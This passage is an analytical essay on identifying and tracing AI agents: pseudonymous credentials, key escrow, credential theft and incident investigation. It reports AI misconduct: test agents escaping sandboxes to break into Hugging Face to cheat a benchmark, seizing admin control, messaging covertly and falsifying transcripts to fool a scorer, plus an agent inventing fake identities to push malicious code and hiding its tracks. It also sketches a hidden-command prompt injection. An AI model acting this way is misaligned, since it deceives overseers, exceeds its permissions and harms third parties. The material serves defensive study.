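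China's planned national identity system for agents does include a procedure for opening a pseudonym to find the agent's owner. The Ministry of Public Security holds the owner's verified identity, and the State Information Center, another government body, holds the record of which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither can identify an agent's owner alone, and the businesses that deal with the agent have neither record. Services that require accountability check a signed proof with every call, so a canceled agent is rejected the next time it calls one. The system was due to launch between July and September 2026. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, whose authors work for organizations involved in the system, describes the design before launch and includes no measurements of how well it works.

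#### Counting holders instead of agents

A limit of one credential per person works because each person has one body to check. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent's uniqueness would have to depend on properties such as its model, its operator and its declared capabilities. The consultant could change the model or the declared capabilities in seconds. It makes more sense to limit how many pseudonyms each responsible person or company can have, and let holders run as many agents as they need under those pseudonyms.

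The holder must then give her agents some authority without giving them her secret. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya designed their credentials so that lending one effectively means lending them all. This discourages people from renting out their identities, but it would be dangerous if 40 sub-agents each needed a copy of the consultant's secret.

She could instead sign a limited permission for each sub-agent, like the buyer's delegation token. Ramil and colleagues record who owns an agent separately from this temporary permission. Arbel and colleagues propose something similar for a lasting legal entity they call an A-corp. The tokens its agents use are tied to its master key, so an investigator can trace an action from the token to the A-corp and the human behind it. Canceling one agent's token needn't affect the others.

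Ordinary software should do the signing and checking, without requiring the language model's approval. *Toward Web 4.0* describes an experiment in which agents were supposed to verify each other's credentials but sometimes agreed to skip the check.

### When three of five must agree

A single opener could be bribed or hacked, or could open pseudonyms out of curiosity. Kilian and Petrank therefore recommend allowing for several escrow agents, and Camenisch and Lysyanskaya say that several parties could share the opener's job. For example, a court office, a privacy regulator, a university, a consumer group and a trade association could each hold a share of the opener's key, and any three would have to agree to open a pseudonym.

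Chaum described splitting a key among trustees so that its owner could recover it after losing her device. One way to split a key is to hide it as the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, then give each body a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two bodies together learn nothing about the key. The bodies can also apply their shares directly to one sealed value, so they never have to assemble the full key, which would open everyone's pseudonym.

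Suppose that each of the five bodies has a 0.05 probability of being corrupted, independently of the others, and that corrupted bodies work together. The probability that exactly three are corrupted is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², because there are ten ways to choose three bodies from five. Adding the chances of four or five gives a probability of wrongful opening of about 0.0012. With a single opener, it would be 0.05, about 43 times as high.

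Requiring agreement could also block valid requests, since some bodies may not respond. If each of the five responds in time with a probability of 0.9, again independently, at least three do so about 99.1% of the time. A single opener would do so 90% of the time. The rate is higher with five because the system still works when two are missing.

| Bodies that must agree, out of five | Probability of wrongful opening | Valid requests that succeed |
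|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 99.999% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 59.0% |

These figures depend heavily on the bodies being independent. Suppose each still has a 0.05 chance of being corrupted or coerced, but 0.02 of that comes from a single secret government order that would force all five to cooperate. The probability of a wrongful opening rises to about 0.020, more than 17 times the original estimate. Adding more bodies under the same government wouldn't bring it below 0.02. The success rate also depends on independence, since five offices that close for the same public holiday can't answer a request that day.

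One remedy is to put no more than two of the five bodies in any one country, so that no government can force an opening alone. Every valid request would then need cooperation across borders, which would usually take longer. Governments could still put pressure on each other, and the five bodies might all use the same cloud company or the same faulty software.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that escrow gives attackers a valuable target. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), by eleven cryptographers and security researchers, examined the dangers at a time when governments wanted ways to get at encryption keys. A thief who gets a key that unlocks everyone's messages can do far more damage than one who steals a single person's key.

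Identity escrow reduces this risk. The opener has nothing to do until someone requests an opening, so Kilian and Petrank suggest that its equipment could be kept in a bank vault. A thief with the opener's key would also need the sealed values from services' logs and the names from the issuer's list. But a thief who stole only the list would still learn who had registered to run agents, though not what their agents had done.

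Another objection is that states will widen the grounds for opening pseudonyms. A system built to find people whose agents damage hotel bookings could later be used to find people whose agents collect evidence of police violence. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's agreed conditions offer limited protection, because B ÷ Aᵏ gives the same result whether or not the opener respects them, so holders have to rely on the law and on officials willing to refuse such requests.

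*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that a state able to compel both Chinese agencies can identify anyone in the system, and that a cryptographic split has the same limit when everyone holding a share is in one jurisdiction. It argues that dividing the information between agencies at least leaves a record in both. That would help if a court or the public could inspect the records, but much less if both agencies kept them secret. The paper also suggests choosing a design according to whether companies or the state are the greater threat to users. If the state is the greater threat, an escrow system it runs seems a bad choice. Services could instead accept agents that nobody can name, but require a deposit and limit what the agents may do.

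Users could also get around the system if they could easily replace their pseudonyms. The main answer is to limit how many credentials each person can have. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) adds a limit on use by giving each person a fixed number of anonymous tokens per period. If the consultant had 100 tokens a day, her 40 sub-agents would have to share them, and starting 400 more wouldn't get her more tokens.

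Both limits fail if people sell their credentials. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of a market in which poor people sell their identifiers to AIs. Opening such a pseudonym would identify the seller, who might know nothing about the agent. Companies create a similar problem because one person can own 20 of them. An issuer would therefore have to check who owns each company before giving it a pseudonym.

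*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also asks whether punished operators should be allowed to create new agents. A lifetime ban seems too harsh for a consultant whose agent made one mistake, and it would give her a strong reason to buy someone else's credential. The issuer could instead let her start again with small orders.

Finally, opening a pseudonym may take too long. Requests for domain owners' details took days on average, and three bodies in different countries might take longer. For many incidents the delay doesn't matter much, because the supplier can block the pseudonym in seconds and message its holder without knowing her name. The supplier needs the name to recover its losses, but that can usually wait.

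The objection is much stronger if the holder doesn't answer and her agent moves on to other suppliers. The agent will have a different pseudonym at each one, so the first victim can't tell the others which pseudonym to look for. To stop the agent, someone has to connect the reported pseudonym to the credential behind it and cancel that credential, which already requires part of the opening procedure.

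A local opening would be enough for this if the association that issued the credential knew its members only by pseudonym. The five bodies could allow any two of them to order a 24-hour suspension, using a separate key that wouldn't also give them the name. The probabilities in the table imply about a 2% chance that at least two bodies would be corrupted and could suspend any pseudonym they chose. That risk would be far too high for revealing names, but it may be acceptable for a suspension that ends the next day.

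## How each level of identity is forged or stolen

A signature or an ID is only useful if nobody else can produce it. Chan and colleagues describe three ways to abuse an agent's ID:

- **Tampering.** An attacker changes the ID on its way to the recipient, for example by replacing the travel company's name with a competitor's.
- **ID spoofing.** An attacker invents an ID and claims that a trusted issuer wrote it.
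- **Instance spoofing.** An attacker takes a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent.

If the issuer signs each ID, tampering and ID spoofing both fail. Changing one character makes the signature check fail, and nobody can sign an invented ID without the issuer's key. But the signature doesn't prevent instance spoofing, because an exact copy of a signed ID passes the same check. Preventing that requires tying the ID to what this particular agent sends, for example by having the agent sign every request with a key that only it holds.

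An attacker's main options are then to steal a key or to get an honest issuer to sign something false. Theft of this kind is already common in ordinary computing. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, identity compromise played a part in 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025. That figure is not limited to break-ins involving agents.

### Agent instances: copied names and stolen tokens

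A bot can copy another bot's user-agent string without stealing anything. In 2014 the security company Incapsula reported that about 4% of visits labeled as Google's search crawler were fake. Websites usually admit that crawler because they want to appear in search results, so the false name got past rules that would have stopped an unknown bot. The figure is old, and there seems to be no comparable one for AI agents.

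Many agents carry API keys or bearer tokens. Services accept these as proof of identity, so an attacker who steals one can pose as the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that neither proves who is presenting it, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lost a key this way in March 2026. One of its researchers had put an agent dashboard online, and a bug silently turned off the login. A thief took an API key from the dashboard and used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. According to METR (2026), the extra traffic didn't stand out because its own tests use so much model access. The model developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill. Because the key belonged to METR's account, the developer couldn't separate the thief's requests from METR's using account records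 alone.

In September 2026, Google warned that attackers were using AI agents to automate credential theft. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into one organization's cloud systems earlier that year and ran a group of agents from there. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials belonging to others. Google also found a server that was sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services.

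Google hadn't yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets when it issued the warning. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) describes a later Google report of a system that found and exploited software flaws without human intervention.

### Model providers: relabelled and resold models

A model's identity is usually forged with a false label. The best measurement so far comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested unofficial resellers and found that nearly half of the models looked mislabelled. The resellers' paying customers had not caught the false labels. If the travel company had bought its model from one of these resellers, the room supplier might complain to a developer whose model had nothing to do with the deletions.

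An attacker can mislabel a model on purpose. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home could have the agent claim to be a well-known hosted one, and investigators might then spend days asking the wrong company to search its logs. Agents sometimes give a false name even without such an instruction, as Pasquini and colleagues' decoys showed.

The model can also be genuine while the account behind it is stolen. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google saw more people buying and selling access to AI accounts in 2026, and that the average advertised price more than doubled during the year. If a thief runs an agent on one of these accounts, a fingerprint test would correctly identify the model and the developer could find the right session, but the name on the account would be the victim's.

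### Deploying organizations: stolen keys and false certificates

A signing key is the most damaging thing to steal from an organization, because the thief can use it to make new credentials. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens and read email at more than 20 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's systems also accepted its signatures on tokens for government email.

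*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide for US government agencies, recommends limiting each signing key to the smallest reasonable group of customers and rejecting its signatures everywhere else. Galluzzo told Fierce Network (*Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*) that attacks with a stolen signing key are much harder to detect because what the thief signs looks legitimate.

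Attackers can also obtain a false certificate with a genuine signature. In 2011, someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. One covered Google's websites, and attackers used it to spy on people in Iran. Most browsers accepted it because DigiNotar's signature on it was genuine.

In 2017, Doowon Kim and colleagues at the University of Maryland reported tracing 189 malicious Windows programs with valid signatures to 111 certificates. About two-thirds of the certificates appeared to be stolen from legitimate owners. Fraudsters had obtained about another quarter, mostly by applying in a real company's name and in a few cases through a shell company. Because the researchers started from known malware, their results don't show how often certificates are stolen overall. But they suggest that shell companies are a small part of the problem,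 perhaps because impersonating an established company is easier than setting up a new one.

### People: stolen accounts, purchased checks and synthetic faces

Records at this level can be wrong even when nothing has been stolen. NIST notes that people commonly give their passwords to agents, so a service may be unable to tell the user from the agent. A thief with the same password would look the same to the service.

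In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He got through four video interviews, and he passed a background check because the identity belonged to a real person. His photo was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 realized something was wrong when the laptop it had sent him started loading malware.

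People are bad at spotting synthetic faces. In an experiment Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published in 2022, participants trying to tell AI-generated faces from photographs of real people were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The experiment used still pictures, and identity checks that ask for live video should be harder to fool. However, many of the published figures on how well these checks work come from the companies that sell them.

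A buyer can get past a biometric check by using a real person instead of a synthetic face. In 2023, journalists found sellers in China offering World ID, the credential now associated with Tools for Humanity, for about $30. The sellers had used the irises of people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Phone checks are much cheaper to get past. University of Cambridge researchers reported in December 2025 that verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of about 26 cents in the United States and nearly $5 in Japan.

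Chan and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. This risk should deter the travel consultant, who needs her ID for work, much more than someone who sells a credential they never planned to use.

#### An agent that invented people

*Incident Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026, describes agents that made up identities for themselves. AISI was testing how well several models could attack a simulated network. It had given them open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

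In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

The fake identities therefore got past GitHub's sign-up process but not past a person who reviewed the code. They were meant to look like several independent people who agreed with each other, so a limit on accounts per person would have made the attempt harder even if GitHub never learned anyone's name.

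The agent also left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used those accounts. Anyone who assumed each account belonged to a single agent would have misread what happened. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and can't be sure when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world.

### Making a stolen credential less useful

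#### Keys that can't leave the machine

A company can keep its private key in a chip that signs messages without releasing the key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require hardware protection for signing keys in all but the lowest-risk government systems. An issuer can also divide a signing key among several bodies, and an opener can do the same with the key that reveals the names behind pseudonyms.

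A thief who controls the machine may still be able to use the chip to sign things. The attacker in Google's six-hour case worked from inside the victim's cloud systems, so the traffic came from the victim's own network addresses. A check that accepts only familiar machines or addresses wouldn't have helped much. But the hardware does prevent the thief from taking the key elsewhere, so cleaning or disconnecting the machine ends the misuse.

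#### Proof of possession

Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself. One common version, DPoP, works like this:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The issuer puts a hash of the public key in the agent's token.
3. For each request, the agent signs a short statement with the private key. The statement includes the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, and a number that the agent uses only once.
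4. The service checks that the signature matches the key in the token and that the statement is recent and new.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't complete the third step. But if the agent stores its private key in an ordinary file beside the token, a thief can copy both. The statement also doesn't cover the contents of the request, so it can't show that nobody changed them.

#### Short lifetimes

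If a thief steals a credential at a random moment in its lifetime L, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the credential stays usable for L/2 on average.

| What the thief copies | Lifetime | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| API key | 90 days | 45 days |
| Access token | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Access token at the NIST draft's recommended limit | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
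| Refresh token, which its holder can exchange for new access tokens | 30 days | 15 days |
| Cloud company's signing key for many customers, at the draft's limit | 30 days | 15 days |
| Signing key for an organization's own system, at the draft's limit | 1 year | 6 months |

The averages hold only if the theft happens at a random moment. A thief who intercepts a credential as the issuer sends it can use it for its full lifetime, while one who finds it in an old backup may find it has already expired.

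The table also shows why renewal matters. If a thief copies both the 10-minute token and its 30-day refresh token, their average period of access rises from five minutes to 15 days. It can be longer if each exchange also produces a new refresh token. A thief with the signing key isn't limited by any token's lifetime, because they can make new tokens.

Giving credentials a medium lifetime doesn't help much if the owner notices a theft fairly soon. If a credential lasts L days and the owner cancels it d days after it is stolen, where d is less than L, the thief can use it for d − d²/2L days on average. The thief who stole METR's key had about 21 days. If the key had expired every 90 days, the thief would have had about 18.5 days on average. A 10-minute token would have been far better in principle, but the thief had also set up lasting access to the machine and could perhaps have collected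 each new token as it arrived.

Five minutes can also be long enough for an agent to delete a large number of reservations, since it could send 3,000 requests at 10 a second.

#### Revocation

Revocation ends a credential early, but somebody first has to notice the theft, which took METR three weeks. Word of the revocation then has to reach every service that accepts the credential. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they keep accepting a canceled token until it expires. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that cutting off all of a user's access tokens in such a system can be extremely complicated, if it is possible at all. They recommend combining short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens. The issuer can then refuse to renew access, and the thief can use the current token only until it expires.

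Replacing a signing key has the same weakness. In 2016, Microsoft created the key that the email hackers later stole, and its systems still accepted the key's signatures in 2023.

#### Public logs of what issuers sign

After the DigiNotar break-in, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Major browsers now reject most website certificates unless the issuing authority has submitted them to these logs. Google can search the logs for certificates issued in its name that it never requested. The travel company could do the same if issuers of agent credentials kept a similar log.

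A log can expose a false certificate only if somebody checks it, and it can't show that someone has stolen the key to a real one. A front company's certificate would appear in the log under the company's own name, so nobody would have a reason to object.

Public logs give information to attackers as well. METR suspects its thief found the unprotected dashboard by looking through recently registered websites, possibly in Certificate Transparency lists. If a log had an entry for each of the travel company's 40 sub-agents, competitors might learn which cities it was buying in. Logging only the company's main key would avoid this, but the company then couldn't use the log to spot a false credential for a single agent.

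### A real company's signature on a hijacked agent

Suppose the travel company uses all of these defences. It keeps its key in hardware, its tokens last 10 minutes, its agents sign every request, and it checks the public log every day. The Lisbon sub-agent then reads a web page with a hidden command to delete reservations. The sub-agent sends the deletion requests, and the company's software signs them as usual.

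The supplier's checks all pass, correctly, because the travel company exists, the key belongs to it, and its own agent sent the requests. The attacker never stole or forged a credential. But the signature doesn't show whether anyone at the company wanted the reservations deleted.

Attackers have used the same gap to distribute software. According to Diario TI's *Google detecta agentes de IA capaces de automatizar el robo masivo*, a group known as TeamPCP reportedly used compromised but legitimate accounts to spread altered components through PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, where developers download code. Checking only the publisher's name would not have exposed the attack, because the accounts belonged to real publishers.

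Verifying a person doesn't verify the agent either, since an agent that uses the buyer's own account looks just like her.

Tracing an agent to a person can be unreliable even when each link is usually correct. Suppose the links from agent to company, from company to employee account, and from account to human are each correct 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are correct about 86% of the time. If one infected laptop tends to cause several of the errors at once, the figure is somewhat higher, but it can't exceed 95%.

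The organizations that issue credentials know about this limit. The foundation behind the vLEI wants agents to carry proof of which company they act for, but Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that the foundation also says agents need limits on their authority and rules that software enforces while they run. Galluzzo and Regenscheid similarly advise services to consider how someone is using a token, and not to grant access just because it is valid. The room supplier could have noticed that a customer who had only ever booked rooms was deleting thousands of reservations, and paused the requests until someone called the travel company.

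### When the evidence points to the victim

If an attacker uses no ID, the supplier at least knows that it doesn't know who is responsible. If the attacker uses the travel company's stolen key, the supplier sees a valid signature that identifies the wrong party, and it may stop looking for the attacker.

Even a small rate of theft can make this mistake common. Suppose 10,000 companies sign their agents' requests. In one year, thieves steal the keys of 10 companies and use them for attacks, while two other companies carry out attacks under their own names. Of the 12 companies whose signatures appear on attacks, 10 are victims, although 99.9% of all the companies kept their keys safe. These numbers are invented, but the number of companies that sign their own attacks is probably small, since a company planning an attack has good reason not to sign it. A valid signature therefore identifies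 the responsible company more reliably after an accident than after a deliberate attack.

The victim may also have to pay. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose key someone apparently stole in February 2026. Their usual monthly AI bill was about $180, and the thief ran up about $82,000 in two days. One of the developers said Google hadn't offered to reduce the bill. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion also used stolen user credentials, so an innocent user's name in a log could have misled an investigator.

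Chan and colleagues worry that people may come to trust IDs too much, and that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They say an ID shouldn't be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation, and that everyone who can see an ID should be able to find out if someone has compromised it.

Finding other evidence can be difficult. Network addresses would help clear the travel company if the thief used a computer elsewhere, but would make it look guilty if the thief worked from inside its systems. The company could show that its logs contain no deletion requests from any of the 40 sub-agents, but the supplier might reply that the company had edited them. Copies of the logs that the company had already been sending to an outside firm would be much more convincing, because neither the company nor a thief inside its systems could quietly change them later.

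The supplier has to block the stolen key before that argument is settled, even if the travel company's other sub-agents share the key and have to stop booking too.

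## What incident tracing needs

Tracing an incident involves stopping the activity, warning other victims, reconstructing what happened, and assigning responsibility. These tasks are separate, so the room supplier can block the travel company's key before anyone knows who sent the deletion requests.

These tasks have very different deadlines. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so responders had only hours to stop them. A warning is useful while its recipients can still act on it, for example by changing a password. Reconstruction can take weeks if someone saves the records in the first few days, and a court can take years to assign responsibility.

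### One intrusion, two investigations

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they reached it, and between July 11 and 13 they were inside Hugging Face's systems, looking for a way to cheat on the test.

| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | An intruder was in its systems | Nothing that connected its agents to Hugging Face |
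| July 16–17 | The intruder was an autonomous agent running on an unknown model | Someone had attacked Hugging Face, where OpenAI was a customer |
| July 19 | No change | Agents in one of its tests were behaving suspiciously inside its own network |
| July 20 | The intruder probably came from OpenAI | The same |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without learning whose agents they were. On July 13 it locked them out and contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working from a machine that one of Modal's customers had rented. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of an outside inquiry. Modal also didn't need to know who was behind the agents, only which machine to cut off.

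On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this under July 16.) The two companies were discussing the same intrusion, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and its staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. They had no reason to suspect a link to Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Hugging Face also said that its investigation had found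 the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's confirmation roughly ten days after the intrusion.

The two companies made the connection through stolen property, without using an agent ID or signature. The server name could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say in its report when Hugging Face noticed it.

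### The shared credential

OpenAI's agents got their software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. By design, many of them logged in with the same credential. OpenAI reports that from May onwards, agents used this credential to leave each other notes in the store, which became an unofficial message board. As with a key shared by the travel company's 40 sub-agents, login records could show that some agent had written a note, but not which one.

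A shared credential is also awkward to revoke. In early July the agents' activity knocked the store offline, and staff investigating found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store down, revoked the agents' credentials, and stopped giving the shared credential to new runs. This cut off every agent, including those that had only been fetching packages.

Removing the shared credential didn't give each agent its own identity. Tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents found another way to leave messages, which according to Willison needed no login. OpenAI could no longer tell from the log even which group of agents a message came from.

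OpenAI's list of remedies includes tools for halting tests by workload, type of agent, or task, but it doesn't mention a separate credential for each agent. Stopping whole groups is sensible in an emergency. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests, and if it can't quickly tell which ones are attacking someone, it can stop them all and repeat the harmless runs later. A provider whose customers are using the agents for real work would find it much harder to justify stopping them all.

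The credentials that the agents used at Hugging Face, by contrast, did name people. On July 10 an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The names on those accounts were useless for finding the attacker, but Hugging Face needed them to warn the people affected.

### Telling 1,200 agents apart

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. The board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. These made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

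Wijk and colleagues separated the agents roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI searched its records for ExploitGym runs between July 7 and 13 whose transcripts contained the board's address. It found 1,196. Together with transcripts it had supplied earlier, this made about 1,300.
2. The investigators took a message from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written it. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more.
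3. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had checked the clock and estimated the times in between. When they tested this on about 139,000 known times, the estimate was typically about 12 seconds off, though the worst was off by about nine hours.
4. They used an AI model to search every transcript for signs that the agent had taken part in the attack.

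They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The quality of the result depended heavily on which records OpenAI handed over. Its earlier set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for known signs of the intrusion. When the investigators sampled 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could match only three to the agents that wrote them in that set, and a closer search by OpenAI found six. Selecting records by what people already suspected had left out most of the agents involved. A victim who asks a provider for "the relevant logs" could easily get a similar selection without realizing it.

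#### Names the agents chose

The agents had given themselves names on the board, such as PHASEONE10841 and JAN183411. At first the investigators weren't sure that each name belonged to one agent. The fuller set of transcripts showed that each name usually did, although there were some cases of mistaken identity.

Some agents also encountered impersonation, and on July 13 they began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, 19 names had published a public key and there were 429 signed messages. The agents could now recognize each other by working pseudonyms that nobody had issued, one for each agent instance. These signatures would not have helped Hugging Face trace the agents to OpenAI, because no key was linked to the company.

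Names and keys also wouldn't have shown how the agents came to work together. None of them had started any of the others, so a record of ancestors and descendants would have listed hundreds of unrelated agents. They found each other on the board, where some handed out work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Reconstructing an incident like this requires the messages between agents as well as each agent's identity.

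#### How far to trust the records

About 7% of the transcripts were false in places. Some agents had made a transcript show one command while a different one ran. They were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments. But a record that an agent can alter is weak evidence on its own, however precisely it identifies the agent.

The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on July 20, but agents had administrator control of the system that held it by July 19. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board's contents but couldn't rule it out. A copy from July 13 would have been better evidence.

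The investigators also could read only a small part of the material themselves. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free model access. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. They published on August 26, four weeks after starting. According to The Decoder, METR had already acknowledged that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

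Hugging Face reconstructed the attack with much less. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13. Hugging Face recovered these actions mainly from logs the agents left on the Modal customer's machine, then compared those logs with its own. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

The summary refers to "the agent" throughout, as if there had been only one. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done to its systems and repair them without being able to count the agents involved. OpenAI had a stronger reason to count them, because it needed to learn why its agents had cooperated and which had led the attack.

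### Would an agent ID have helped?

An agent ID probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much. A company issues IDs to agents it expects to deal with outsiders, and OpenAI thought these agents were offline. Even if each agent had carried an ID, nothing would have forced its requests to include it, since they reached Hugging Face through other companies' machines and with other people's credentials.

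The agents were using real users' credentials, so they would have looked to Hugging Face like users running ordinary scripts. Hugging Face could in theory refuse any agent without an ID, but to keep these agents out, it would have had to demand proof from its human users too.

The agents' network address was a cruder identifier, but one they didn't have to supply. On July 10, according to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face turned some of them away as bots because their requests were coming from an OpenAI server. If that address had been linked to a monitored contact, Hugging Face would have had someone to call. This would have worked best before the agents moved to the Modal customer's machine, because after that the address would have led there instead.

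IDs inside OpenAI would have been more useful. With a separate login to the package store for each agent, staff investigating in early July could have seen which runs had taken administrator control and which other agents had been leaving messages. That might have made the message board harder to overlook. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response didn't yet understand the board's significance.

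However, OpenAI had already missed a chance to act when it did know enough. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that another internal team had noticed the board, and some unauthorized internet access, a month earlier. A more precise ID would have shown the responders which agents were involved, but they could have stopped the whole test without it.

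#### Comparing notes sooner

Better contact could have made the most difference in the week between July 13 and July 20. By July 16 Hugging Face had extracted technical clues from the intruder's actions, though its public post didn't list them. If it had sent them privately to the main AI companies that day and asked each to check its systems, OpenAI should have recognized the OpenAI server name almost immediately, provided the clues included it.

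Hugging Face could have sent a hash of each stolen credential to do this, instead of the credential itself. A company could then recognize a credential it already held without learning any new ones.

Speed still mattered even though Hugging Face was safe by then. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found secrets the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package store. In another run that day, agents took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. If Hugging Face's clues had reached someone at OpenAI with the authority to stop the tests on July 16, both incidents might have been avoided.

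### When the victim doesn't notice

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew it had an intruder. In the cases that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, most of the victims hadn't noticed anything, so the tracing had to start from Anthropic's own test records. Even if Anthropic's models had signed every request with a perfect ID, the signatures would have been in logs that nobody had a reason to read.

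In such cases, the company behind the agent also needs a way to contact the victim. Anthropic knew whose agents they were, but a warning is useful only if it reaches someone at the other organization who can act on it. A small company with no published security contact might ignore an email saying that an AI had broken into its systems, because it would look like a scam.

The Medicare portal case took longer. OpenAI's agents accessed the portal in June 2026, and OpenAI told the government in September. Three months would be far too long for an intrusion that exposed patients' details. An ID could have shortened the wait only if someone running the portal had noticed the access and looked up whose agent it was. Otherwise the government had to wait for OpenAI to find the access in its own records and then report it. Anonymity can't explain any delay between finding and reporting, because by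 then the company knows its own agents were responsible.

Spain's data-protection authority dealt with a case involving an AI agent in 2026. If such a case involves a personal-data breach, EU law requires the "controller," the organization that decides why and how to use the data, to report it. The controller normally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

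That organization could be the one whose agent caused the breach or the one the agent broke into. In the second case, the party that must report probably knows the least about the agent. It can still report on time because it only has to describe what happened to the data, not identify the intruder.

### When a human is directing the agent

In 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the company's Claude models for spying. It targeted about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. Anthropic reported that November that humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

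Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed the group's accounts as it found them, told the affected organizations, and brought in the authorities. It could do all of this without knowing the spies' names. Each account worked as a pseudonym that Anthropic could cut off to stop the agents, and Anthropic used information about the targets from the sessions to warn the victims.

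Assigning responsibility was much harder. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, but it named no individuals. Some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details others needed to check the claim or search their own systems. An identity check when the group opened its accounts might have slowed it down, but a state can give its spies genuine documents in false names. The check would therefore have been least reliable for state-sponsored attackers, whose identities mattered most.

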